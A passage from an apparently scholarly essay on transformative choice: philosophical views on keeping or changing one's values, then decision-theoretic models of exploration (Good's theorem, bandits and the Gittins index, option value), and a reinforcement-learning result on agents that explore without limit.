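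These are difficulties for talk of successive selves, though Parfit warned against taking it too literally. The Russian can instead defend his ideals using Parfit's distinction between ideals and conditional preferences. He wants the peasants to have the land even if his feelings change, so his wish is an ideal. A liking for durian is usually a conditional preference.

The distinction removes many objections to trying something new. A man who enjoys sleeping until noon at weekends has no reason to protect that pleasure from a change that would also end his wish for it. He only has to worry about the months when he would be woken at five and still want to sleep in.

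Ideals are harder to give up in advance. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but expects to value security, status, wealth and tranquillity in twenty years. If he gave equal weight to both sets of values, he might have to avoid signing political petitions that could embarrass his conservative later self. Parfit thinks giving them equal weight would be irrational for anyone who believes that values can be better or worse justified, because the young man would be treating what he considers worthless as equal to what he considers worthwhile.

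The philosopher Bricker's *Prudence* describes a person with no such scruples. In Bricker's sense, a prudent person acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want, and whenever possible also makes himself want what he gets. A prudent Russian might train himself to enjoy being a landlord. Bricker does not claim that being prudent in this way is rational, and for someone with ideals it often would not be.

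But a person may expect to grow wiser. Parfit replies that if the young man knows which view he will come to hold, and believes it will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind. This reply works only when he can predict the new view. A woman may expect motherhood to teach her something about what matters without having any idea what, so she has no view to adopt in advance.

Parfit also takes seriously the worry that it is arrogant to assume that one's present values are right. He points out that this doubt is equally a reason to listen to anyone else who seems as likely to be right, so it gives one's future self no special authority. Someone considering the vampire's offer should therefore listen to thoughtful people who turned it down as well as to those who accepted.

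Even an ideal does not always give a person reason to act once they have lost it. Parfit writes that from the age of seven until he was twenty-four, he most wanted to be a poet, and that he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he thought no less of poetry, and few people would say that he still had a strong reason to write poems. The Russian's ideal has a firmer basis because it concerns the peasants, who will need the land even if his feelings change.

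### Projects that give a life its point

The British philosopher Bernard Williams was interested in what people would have left if they gave up the things they cared about most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bernard Williams*, he spent much of his career trying to explain how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life projects.

Many desires depend on a person expecting to be alive. Someone wants dinner this evening because she expects to be here and hungry. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams argued that people also have desires that give them a reason to go on living, which he called categorical desires. He called the commitments that provide such a reason ground projects. A ground project can be altruistic, like a political cause, or something like painting, and it may conflict with morality. Williams thought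 it could be unreasonable to expect a person to give up such a project for the general good, since without it she might have no interest in living in the improved world.

If the general good cannot always justify giving up a ground project, curiosity rarely will. A composer who lives for her music has a strong reason to refuse an experience that is likely to end her interest in it. But the experience might also give her a new ground project, such as raising a child, and her later life would then still have a point. Williams would say that she has to judge from her present perspective, and that a project she will care about only after the change gives her no reason now to go through with it. This is a good defence of a composer who refuses, but it offers much less to one who is already tired of composing and is looking for something else to live for.

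A ground project can also require a person to accept an unknown outcome. In *Moral Luck*, Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family for Tahiti, believing that he can become a great artist there. This project gives his life its point, but he cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. His family could fairly complain that he had other commitments.

### Decisions that change the chooser

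On its philosophy blog, Oxford University Press credits the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit with recognizing how serious the problem of transformative choice is before Paul did. In *Opting* (1985), Ullmann-Margalit proposed that decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for atoms or the universe as a whole.

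Ullmann-Margalit called a big decision "opting" when it changes a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be undone. The person knows this when she decides, and the life she turned down stays in her mind afterwards. Opting differs from converting, in which a person changes just as sharply but feels compelled to, and from drifting, in which she takes one small step after another and realises only later that her life has changed direction. A couple may drift into marriage by sharing a flat, then a bank account, then a dog.

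Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became just as boring as they were, and was happy. The choice turned out badly by his old standards but well by his new ones. His preferences before and after the change may each be consistent, and she sees no neutral position from which to choose between them and judge whether he decided rightly. She concludes that ordinary rational choice cannot settle such decisions, just as it cannot settle trivial ones, such as which of two identical tins of soup to pick.

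If she is right, the man's happiness does not prove that he chose well. But before the child was born, he also could not have proved that he would do better to stay as he was. Her argument therefore supports keeping present values no more than it supports changing them.

Her conclusion seems too strong to apply to all such decisions, because people stand to lose different kinds of values. If the man disliked the thought of being boring only because he pictured himself bored, his preference was conditional and he had little reason to act on it. The Russian knows that his later self may be content as a landlord, but he still has a reason to bind himself, because his contentment would not help the peasants.

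### Keeping what already has value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He considered this bias the sound part of conservatism. A person may value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, so that a better one would not be a substitute. She may also value it because of its relation to her, as Cohen valued an eraser that he had used for most of his career and did not want to exchange for a new one. He also thought that people should accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything to their requirements.

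A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book in which the essay appears, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes the bias as non-absolute. Cohen did not try to measure it, and in an earlier version of the paper, quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), he warned readers not to expect him to say how much it should count when it conflicts with other truths.

Cohen's argument applies when the new thing replaces the old, as a vampire's life would replace a human one. It does not apply to eating durian, because the eater does not have to give up anything she values. It also applies only to things that have value, so a miser could not use it to defend his miserliness. But if a woman's devotion to her patients is valuable, she has some reason to keep it, even if a different life would give her something better.

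Some of Cohen's readers think more ordinary reasons explain this reluctance. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces it to psychological attachment. People become attached to valuable things in their lives, and even to things of fairly neutral value, and breaking these attachments hurts. This explains reluctance to lose a favourite café well, but it works less well for a transformative experience that ends the attachment along with the thing. A contented vampire would not miss her old friendships, though she might dread the loss in advance and her old friends would certainly feel it.

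Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their outcomes are, can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A thirty-year marriage, for example, has a history that a new one lacks. If that history counts, leaving the marriage destroys more value than it first seems to, and a separate bias may be unnecessary. Another reply, *Warrants to conserve* (2021), suggests that some valuable things directly merit conservation because of particular properties they have. On that view, a person would have to show what about her present values merits keeping, beyond the fact that they exist.

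Cohen's argument may also apply to changes in human nature. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) develop his remarks into an objection to technologies that would enhance people's abilities or characters. They conclude that the objection does not rule out enhancement in general and could even support enhancements that help people keep valuable traits. It may still limit how people should enhance themselves.

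### Testing for bias towards the present

People often favour an existing state of affairs because it exists, a tendency that psychologists call status quo bias. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it. They ask someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad to consider decreasing it. If she thinks that this would be bad too, she should explain why the present amount is about right. If she can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

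Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence, but their reversal test also works for many values. A doctor might object to any change in how much she cares about her work because she would neglect her patients if she cared less and her children if she cared more. That may be a good explanation. Bostrom and Ord also accept explanations based on the difficulty or harm involved in making a change. Being used to the way she is would not be enough by itself.

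The Russian passes the test easily because he objects to change in only one direction. He would be glad to become more generous and fears only becoming less so. Most people with ideals are like him, since few think they are already as honest or kind as they should be. Their ideals therefore have little to do with the status quo.

Bostrom and Ord add a second test. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent treatment to cancel the effect. Years later the water becomes clean again, and the treatment will then leave everyone more intelligent than before. Few people would want to reverse it, which suggests that they had no good objection to greater intelligence.

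A similar story about values is less convincing. Suppose a man who does not want to care more about music has to take a medicine that dulls his interest in it. He attends concerts to compensate, and when he stops taking the medicine he is more devoted to music than ever. He will probably want to stay that way, but by then he is judging by his new tastes. Cohen could also accept that the man should keep his new love of music, since by then it would be an existing thing of value. Bostrom and Ord would treat that answer as an example of the bias they are trying to expose, but Cohen thinks this kind of bias is sometimes reasonable. Their tests give Cohen reason to explain why, but they do not show that he is wrong.

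### Working towards values one only partly grasps

Parfit's discussion leaves out a person who expects to learn what is worth caring about but cannot yet say what she will learn. Agnes Callard describes such people in *Aspiration* (2018). In one of her examples, a student in a music appreciation class cannot yet give a music lover's reason for being there, but she wants more than a good grade, the value of which she already understands. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, meaning that the student acts on a grasp of a value that she knows is incomplete. If a symphony bores her, she concludes that she has more to learn, and she might promise herself a treat for staying awake.

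On Callard's account, someone who aspires to appreciate music hopes that her later self will understand it better, and she looks to that later self for guidance instead of judging her by the fixed standard of her present values. She also does not have to make the change in a single decision. A man can work towards being a father over many years, by spending time with his nieces and learning patience, and he keeps working towards it after his child is born. Callard thus avoids Ullmann-Margalit's picture of two people on either side of a choice, each with complete and incompatible preferences.

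Her account does not justify every change of values. The music student already cares a little about music and has some reason to think there is more in it to value. The Russian now sees nothing admirable in owning the estates and a great deal wrong with it, so it would be unconvincing for him to say that he was slowly learning to appreciate the virtues of a responsible landowner.

An aspirant can also be mistaken. A recruit to a cult may feel that he is gradually coming to see something important, and he too will blame his own shortcomings if he is bored or uneasy. He can protect himself by moving slowly, staying in touch with people outside the group and making sure he can leave. Someone offered the chance to become a vampire can't take these precautions, because a single bite changes her permanently. She could be an aspirant only if she already had some idea of what was worth valuing in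 a vampire's life.

Aspiration is therefore a strong reply to people who want to keep their values exactly as they are, but it does not support choosing in complete ignorance, because the less a person understands a new value, the less she can aspire to it.

### Choosing by the kind of person one is

McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, proposes that people facing transformative experiences should rely mainly on their practical identities, meaning the values, commitments and social roles they endorse on reflection. For example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She does not know what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a good reason to go.

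Valuing something involves seeing reasons to act in certain ways. Someone who values friendship will miss a football match on television to comfort a friend whose mother has died, without having to compare how the two evenings would feel. McQueen thinks major decisions can work the same way. A woman who values family life and caring for others has reasons to become a parent, while one who values solitude and regular travel has reasons against it.

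McQueen accepts that Julia's values may change in ways she cannot predict, but asks why this should affect a decision she is making now. If Julia cares about acting with integrity, she will want her decision to express her present values and the kind of person she wants to become. McQueen allows that someone whose practical identity gives her little guidance could choose for the sake of discovery. For example, a person with no patriotic feeling or family tradition of military service might enlist purely to find out what combat is like. But McQueen suspects that choosing a career in this way lacks depth.

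McQueen also asks whether people could justify their decisions to those affected by them. A woman who asks why her partner married her should not have to hear that he wanted to find out what marriage was like. A better answer would be that he loved her or wanted to share a life with her, and such reasons usually come from a person's practical identity. McQueen would let people decide on the basis of discovery when their values support two options about equally, as they might for someone who wants both a family and the freedom to travel alone.

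Choosing by present values is sensible when the future is unclear, but a person cannot always ignore how she might change. Suppose a woman who values family life has a child and then discovers that she no longer values it. She acted with integrity and for reasons she could have given to anybody, but her child now needs her to care. When other people will depend on a person's later values, she has to consider how likely her present ones are to last.

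Practical identities can also be bad. A loyal member of a violent gang may have every reason, by his own standards, to refuse an experience that would make him gentler. McQueen's demand that he justify himself to the people he affects would count against refusing, but the argument would then rest on more than his identity.

### Which commitments survive

The case for keeping present values is strongest for commitments that protect other people. If someone knows that she would kill or seriously harm others in her new life, she has a reason to refuse it that does not depend on her staying the same. The reversal test does not weaken this reason. Aspiring to the new life does not remove it either, because her future approval will not help her victims. The same is true of obligations to particular people. A man who has promised to nurse his elderly father is still bound by that promise if he becomes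 someone who no longer cares, unless his father releases him.

If a new life would bring a person pain, that pain counts against choosing it as long as she will still mind it, whatever else she comes to value. She can reasonably accept some of the pain to find out what the new life is like, because it is her own, whereas a promise to someone else is not hers alone to set aside.

The case for protecting an ideal is weaker when the ideal rests on a judgement about what is right or worthwhile. A Russian socialist who believes the peasants deserve the land should guard against losing his socialism through comfort and self-interest, because neither bears on whether they deserve it. He should be more open to losing it by learning something, such as that an earlier division of land left peasants hungrier. It is often hard to know in advance which kind of change an experience will cause. A reasonable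 person will take more risks with an ideal she already half doubts than with one she has tested for years.

A ground project gives a person a strong reason to resist change while she still lives for it. It does not oblige her to keep living for it, and a coming change may threaten her less if she can see something in the new life that would give her a reason to go on living. Cohen's bias adds a reason to keep a valuable way of life she already has. He never said how strong that reason was, and it is probably weak when the replacement would be much better.

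Conditional preferences, which matter to a person only while she has them, give her almost no reason to keep them. When deciding whether to become a parent, someone who loves quiet evenings should consider how much she will miss them until she adjusts. After that, she loses nothing by her own standards, and she has no reason to turn down parenthood merely to remain a person who likes quiet evenings.

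## Models in which exploration improves later choices

The value of the information gained can give a person good reason to try something unfamiliar, even if she isn't curious and wants to keep her present values. Decision theorists and economists have worked out how to calculate this value and how far it can offset the danger of an irreversible choice. Their models mostly assume that her values stay fixed and that she can put numbers on the possible outcomes, which L. A. Paul denies in the case of transformative experiences.

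### A trial that pays for itself

A traveller has a familiar breakfast that is worth 5 to her every morning. An unfamiliar one is worth either 10, with probability 0.3, or 0, and its value is the same every morning. On the last day of her trip, she should choose the familiar breakfast, because the unfamiliar one has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3.

With ten mornings left, she should try the unfamiliar breakfast. If it is worth 10, she orders it every day and gets 100 in total. If it is worth nothing, she returns to the familiar one for the other nine days and gets 45. Her expected total is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 45 = 61.5, compared with 50 if she never tries it.

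| Mornings left | Familiar breakfast only | Try the other once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | +1 |
| 10 | 50 | 61.5 | +11.5 |

The trial lowers her expected utility on the first morning from 5 to 3. On each of the nine later mornings, knowing which breakfast is better raises it from 5 to 6.5. These gains total 13.5, or 11.5 after subtracting the first morning's loss of 2. She should also do the trial early, while she still has mornings left to use what she learns.

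The calculation includes no value for novelty itself. If she already knew that the unfamiliar breakfast was worth exactly 3, she would have no reason to order it, even though it would be new to her.

### Free information

If a stallholder offers the traveller a free taste before she orders, the taste is useful even on her last morning. She can then choose the new breakfast, worth 10, if she likes it and the familiar one if she does not, which raises her expected utility from 5 to 6.5.

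The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can never lower a rational person's expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's puzzle about why a gambler should prefer an estimate of a horse's chances based on more evidence, when an estimate based on less may also be correct relative to its evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof and traces its forerunners. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

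The proof needs only one inequality. Let P(Hᵢ) be the person's credence in hypothesis i, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) the probability of observing result k if that hypothesis is true, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act j if it is true. Define

g(k, j) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

The term g(k, j) is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which she would observe result k. Summing it over the results gives the act's expected utility. If she chooses now, the highest expected utility she can get is maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each result, and her expected utility is Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j).

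Let j* be the act she would choose now. After any result k, the best act is at least as good as j*, so maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ g(k, j*). Summing over the results gives

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ Σₖ g(k, j*) = maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever she observes. Free information that could not change her choice is therefore worth nothing in this model. Someone certain to order pineapple gains nothing from a free taste of durian unless she values the taste, or knowing about it, for some other reason.

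In Good's proof, the person learns a statement and becomes certain of it. Tasting durian is different, since nobody can put what she learns into words. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem still holds in such cases. The traveller needs to consider only what she might believe afterwards, for example that she will almost certainly enjoy durian in future, without describing the taste in advance. She must also trust the change in her beliefs. If she supposes that she will end up 90 per cent confident of something, her present confidence in it, under that supposition, must also be 90 per cent.

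This supports Bykvist's view that she can choose rationally without imagining the taste, but it does not help her if she has no credences about her response.

### When looking first can do harm

Skyrms lists several conditions that Good's proof assumes, including that the observation affects neither the facts it concerns nor the acts available later. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, so he can't use it when he needs it. Some ways of learning about one's life have the same problem. A man who tests how much his wife will put up with may make her less patient.

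The person must also be sure that she will respond rationally to what she learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor will put a worm in his brain, making him believe the opposite of any test result, and a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst option. Neither should expect to benefit from information. A recovering gambler might have a similar reason not to learn how a new casino works.

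Good's proof uses the same utilities before and after the observation. A vampire's bite is therefore not free information in his sense, even if it costs no money and does not hurt, because it changes what the person wants. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend Good's result to refining one's own values but set aside transformative changes of preference. They also list other ways the original theorem can fail, such as when other people respond to someone's search for information. For example, a worker who interviews elsewhere only to compare salaries may find that her manager no longer trusts her with long projects.

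The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a case that bears more directly on discovery. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. Before choosing, she can find out for free who the villain is, but then the novel would bore her and she would choose the biography, so she does better not to find out. Someone could defend the theorem by counting reading the spoiled novel as a different act, which would put the case outside the theorem's conditions. Either way, free information can leave a person worse off when part of what she wants is to find something out in a particular way.

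In another of the post's cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person will take if she has no information about their contents, and puts a dollar in that box. If she simply chooses, she can expect to get the dollar. A friend who saw the psychologist fill the boxes offers her a note that is 90 per cent likely to name the right one. If she reads the note, she will follow it, and her expected winnings will fall to 90 cents. Few real choices are like this, though a tennis player may similarly do worse when she starts thinking about her serve.

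Whether Good's theorem holds also depends on how people should evaluate acts. In evidential decision theory, an act is as good as the news that one has performed it, and the theorem fails. Skyrms illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she foresaw that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box beside it holds a thousand dollars. The chooser may look inside the opaque box before deciding, and the predictions remain reliable for people who look. An evidential theorist would refuse to look, because she would then take both boxes whatever she saw, so looking would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

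Outside such cases, the conditions are reasonable for most small trials. Trying a new breakfast does not change a person's basic wants, and chefs do not alter the fruit because they are being watched. But small trials usually take time, effort or money, and Good's theorem does not specify when these outweigh the value of the information.

### Bandits and the Gittins index

Mathematicians study that question with bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines and does not know how well each one pays. Each round, she plays one machine, collects its payout and learns something about it. Playing the machine that looks best now may keep her from finding a better one, while playing the others costs her money. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, applies the same structure to testing drugs and to dating, where someone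 must choose between contacting a new prospect and seeing an earlier date again.

In the standard version, later rewards count for less. A reward n rounds away counts βⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where β is between 0 and 1. If a trip has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each day, the traveller can treat β as 0.9.

John Gittins found a general solution in the 1970s. For each machine, the gambler imagines a second machine that pays a known amount every round. She asks how large that amount would have to be for her to be indifferent between starting on the real machine, with the freedom to switch later, and playing the imaginary one throughout. The answer is the real machine's Gittins index. She should always play the machine with the highest index. Formally, the index is the greatest value she can obtain, by choosing well when to stop, of the ratio

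(expected discounted reward until she stops) ÷ (expected discounted time until she stops).

For the unfamiliar breakfast, the best plan is to stop after one morning if it is worth 0 and never stop if it is worth 10. The expected discounted reward is 0.3 × 10 ÷ (1 − β), and the expected discounted time is 0.3 ÷ (1 − β) + 0.7. The index is the reward divided by the time, which simplifies to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.7β). If β is 0, only the present morning counts and the index is 3. The index exceeds 5, the value of the familiar breakfast, when β is greater than 4/7. At β = 0.9 it is about 8.1, so the traveller should try the unfamiliar breakfast even if the familiar one is worth 8 to her. The difference between 8.1 and the average of 3 is a kind of exploration bonus that comes entirely from the value of information.

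Weber gives figures for drugs that either work or fail. A doctor who thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely expects an untried drug to work half the time. Its index at β = 0.9 is 0.70, so she should test it rather than use a drug she knows works 65 per cent of the time. If the new drug fails on its first patient, its index drops to 0.50. In Weber's comparison of two partly tested drugs, the doctor should choose the one with the shorter record, even though its estimated success rate is lower, because she has more to learn about it.

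The result surprised people in the field. Weber repeats the mathematician Peter Whittle's story about a well-known colleague who was asked what he would say if he heard that the bandit problem had been solved. The colleague replied that it is not the sort of problem that can be solved. The difficulty had been the number of combinations, since ten machines that can each be in ten states make ten billion possible situations. With the index, the gambler can assess each machine separately and needs only a hundred numbers.

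This simplification depends on strong assumptions. The gambler can play only one machine at a time, and the other machines must not change while she leaves them alone. Playing one machine must give her no information about the others. Future rewards must also lose value at a constant rate. As *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* explains, problems with other patterns of discounting, including a fixed number of equally important rounds, generally have no such formula. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the traveller's ten mornings, but with only two breakfasts she can easily calculate the answer directly.

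People's lives rarely meet the second of these conditions. A violinist who stops playing for ten years to try banking will lose some of her technique. The third also often fails, since someone who hates her first year in the army has learned something about how she would like the police. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, note that the index often remains a good guide when it is no longer optimal, and give examples from computing. The index's central idea, comparing an uncertain option with a certain one that would be just as attractive, does not require the theorem's exact conditions.

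They introduce the index with a puzzle about boxes by the economist Martin Weitzman. An open box holds a prize of 10. Opening either of two closed boxes costs 1. The first contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability, and the second contains 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. The person may open as many as she likes but can keep only one prize. If she could open only one closed box, she should choose the first, for an expected 11 after costs, compared with 10.6 from the second. Since she can open both, she should begin with the second, for an expected 11.4, compared with 11.3 if she begins with the first. The second box has an index of 13 and the first has 12, so following the rule gives the right order.

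The long shot comes first because she loses little if it fails. She can still open the other box, and if both are empty she can still take the 10. Exploration is attractive in this puzzle largely because she can look in the other boxes without giving up the open one. If she had to give it up first, even the best plan for opening the others would be worth less than 8, so she should leave them closed.

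### Keeping options open

Someone may want to keep several options available without yet trying any of them. The economist David Kreps gave the standard account of this preference in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). In his model, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it. She is never worse off with a larger menu, and because she does not yet know what she will want, she may strictly prefer it to every smaller one.

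Suppose the traveller has to book tomorrow's breakfast tonight. She thinks she is equally likely to wake up cautious or adventurous. If she is cautious, pineapple will be worth 7 to her and durian 0. If she is adventurous, pineapple will be worth 4 and durian 8. A table with only pineapple is worth 5.5 on average, and one with only durian is worth 4. A table with both is worth 7.5, because she can order pineapple if she is cautious and durian if she is adventurous.

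Kreps inferred people's expectations from their rankings of menus. Besides the preference for larger menus, he required that if adding an item to a menu brings no benefit, adding it after the menu is enlarged brings none either. He proved that a person whose rankings satisfy these conditions behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu by adding up the worth of its best item under each taste. The rankings alone do not show how probable she thinks each taste is, because a likely but mild craving and an unlikely but strong one can produce the same rankings.

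This gives a person a reason to stay in a city with many kinds of work or to avoid unnecessary promises. It doesn't give her a reason to try anything in particular, since she could keep many options open for years and still order pineapple every day.

Having another option can also make information less valuable. In an example from *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026), a doctor is treating a hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first she can either do nothing or put the hand in a cast. If she can also operate, information becomes at least as valuable as before, whatever she believes about the injury. But if the added option is instead gentle exercises, a tolerable compromise for many injuries, minor evidence can become worthless to her. When a sprain and a break seem equally likely, a slight change in her beliefs would no longer change the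 treatment. A woman who can spend weekends looking after her nephews may likewise have less need to find out whether she would enjoy being a parent.

Kreps assumes that a larger menu is never worse, which does not hold for Parfit's young Russian, who wants to bind his older self. The person in Kreps's model accepts each of her possible later tastes as a proper basis for choosing, while the Russian rejects some of his. Flexibility is valuable to people who expect to know better later, but it is dangerous for anyone who, like the Russian, expects to become worse.

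### When a bad trial is a trap

Trying the unfamiliar breakfast was attractive because the traveller could return to her usual one. Suppose instead that if the unfamiliar option turns out badly, there is a probability q that she cannot go back and gets 0 on every remaining morning. A mild example is a food that ruins her digestion for the rest of the trip.

Her expected total over ten mornings is now 30 + 0.7 × (1 − q) × 45, or 61.5 − 31.5q. This equals 50 when q is about 0.37, and above that threshold she should not try. A trial goes badly seven times in ten, so at that threshold her chance of ending up trapped is about 26 per cent.

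Extending the trip does not help much, because it gives her more time in the trap as well as more time to enjoy a discovery. Even over an unlimited number of mornings, the trial is not worthwhile once q is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If q is 1, a bad result is always permanent, and she is choosing between an average of 3 and 5 for every morning of the trip. What she learns then has no value, because she can no longer act on it.

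Some choices, such as having a first child or accepting a vampire's bite, are nearly like this. The advice to try something and see does not apply to them, but they are not necessarily bad choices. If the unfamiliar option were worth 20 with probability 0.3, it would be worth 6 on average, and she should take it as a gamble on a better life, even without the added benefit of being able to change her mind.

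### Preserving what cannot be restored

Two papers from 1974 used this reasoning to support conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much it will be worth undisturbed. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion about irreversible investments in general.

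In a hypothetical example, damming a valley is worth 5 in each of two periods. If the valley is left wild, it is worth 10 per period with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 4 per period. By the end of the first period, biologists will know whether the wild valley is worth 10 or nothing.

If the government builds now, it gets 10 in total. If it waits, it gets 4 on average in the first period. In the second period, it keeps the valley if the valley turns out to be worth 10 and builds the dam if not, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Waiting is therefore worth 11 on average, so the government should wait, even though the dam has the higher average value in each period taken separately. A planner who replaced the valley's uncertain value with its average of 4 would build at once. Henry showed that this common shortcut favours irreversible decisions too much.

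If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, the government should build straight away. It would get 5 in the first period and still have the full choice in the second, for a total of 12. The argument for waiting therefore depends on the government being unable to turn a reservoir back into a wild valley, not on a dislike of risk or of dams. Arrow and Fisher called the benefit of keeping this choice quasi-option value. Here it is 2, the difference between the 7 that the full choice gives in the second period and the 5 that an existing dam would give.

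A similar argument can support keeping an ideal for now. A young woman who is unsure whether her pacifism is right can drop it next year if she concludes that it is wrong. If a career in the army would permanently end her pacifism, she has some reason to put off enlisting while she reads, argues and talks to soldiers. She has this reason even if she thinks pacifism is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

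In his defence of existing value, G. A. Cohen favoured keeping a valuable thing because it is already there, whereas Arrow, Fisher and Henry favour whichever option leaves the other available, which may be the new one. Someone who could return home after a year abroad, but would lose her right to a visa by staying at home now, has this reason to go.

To be worthwhile, waiting also has to bring information. If the biologists never learned anything, waiting would give the government 4 and then 5, which is worse than building at once. People considering parenthood can learn something by waiting, from friends' lives and their own changing circumstances, but on Paul's view they cannot learn the most important thing without having a child. Waiting may also be irreversible, because it can remove the option. A woman of forty who spends another five years deciding whether to have children may no longer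 be able to have them.

### Agents that try everything

Limiting how often one explores can be as important as choosing what to explore. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem about what happens to reinforcement learning agents that never rule anything out. (Michael Cohen, the first author, is not the philosopher G. A. Cohen.) Reinforcement learning agents are computer programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward.

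Much work in this field assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so that every mistake is recoverable. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent acts in endless steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Its environment may be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and the agent cannot rule out any of these at the start.

The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its prospects eventually come arbitrarily close to the best available from its current position. This requirement sounds modest, since an agent that has fallen into a pit meets it by doing as well as possible at the bottom.

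The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, which is that in the agent's actual environment, no course of action has an expected future reward that keeps approaching the maximum. Under the theorem's assumptions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event becomes inaccessible when, from some point on, the agent has no recognizable opportunity to bring it about with more than negligible probability.

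If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second result incapacitation, because an ordinary person has that ability whenever she holds a pen or stands near a road.

The proof depends on a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose an agent tries some sequence of actions a thousand times and then never tries it again. There is a possible environment that has looked exactly the same so far, but in which the thousand-and-first attempt would bring perfect reward forever. In that environment, the agent's expected reward would never approach the best achievable.

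Suppose that a sequence of actions has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time it is attempted. The agent's chance of surviving a hundred attempts is at most about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving five hundred is below 1 per cent. As the number of attempts increases, its chance of survival approaches zero. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunity to make these attempts disappears.

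Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that come close to the best prospects only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

An agent that maximizes expected utility does not have to behave like this. In one of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 every time after that. The agent thinks there is an even chance that this moment will never come. Trying the second action at the beginning raises expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at the hundredth step and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward has dropped to about 1 in 103, and another attempt is not worth the lost reward. The agent can therefore stop exploring and may miss the better action.

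One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not be sure what he was missing. The theorem suggests his caution was sensible, because anyone who insists on settling every such question will eventually jump.

The result is a reason not to explore without limit, but it has little bearing on any single experiment. People do not live for ever and need not take seriously every possibility a computer could describe. Still, the result undermines the tempting argument that we should accept an unknown life because it might be wonderful and we would never know if we refused. That argument would apply equally to the next offer, and to the same dangerous offer after any number of bad results.

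As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that, under certain conditions, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. The mentor must be safe but need not be an expert. Similarly, a climber who follows a friend's route up a mountain may never discover a better one, but she is unlikely to step on a loose ledge.

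### Becoming surer about what one already has

People also explore options that they expect to reject. Somebody with a satisfactory job may interview for one that looks worse and return more confident that she should stay. The economist Zeyu He tries to explain this in a preprint, *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025), which divides the value of exploring between finding a better alternative and learning how good one's present situation is.

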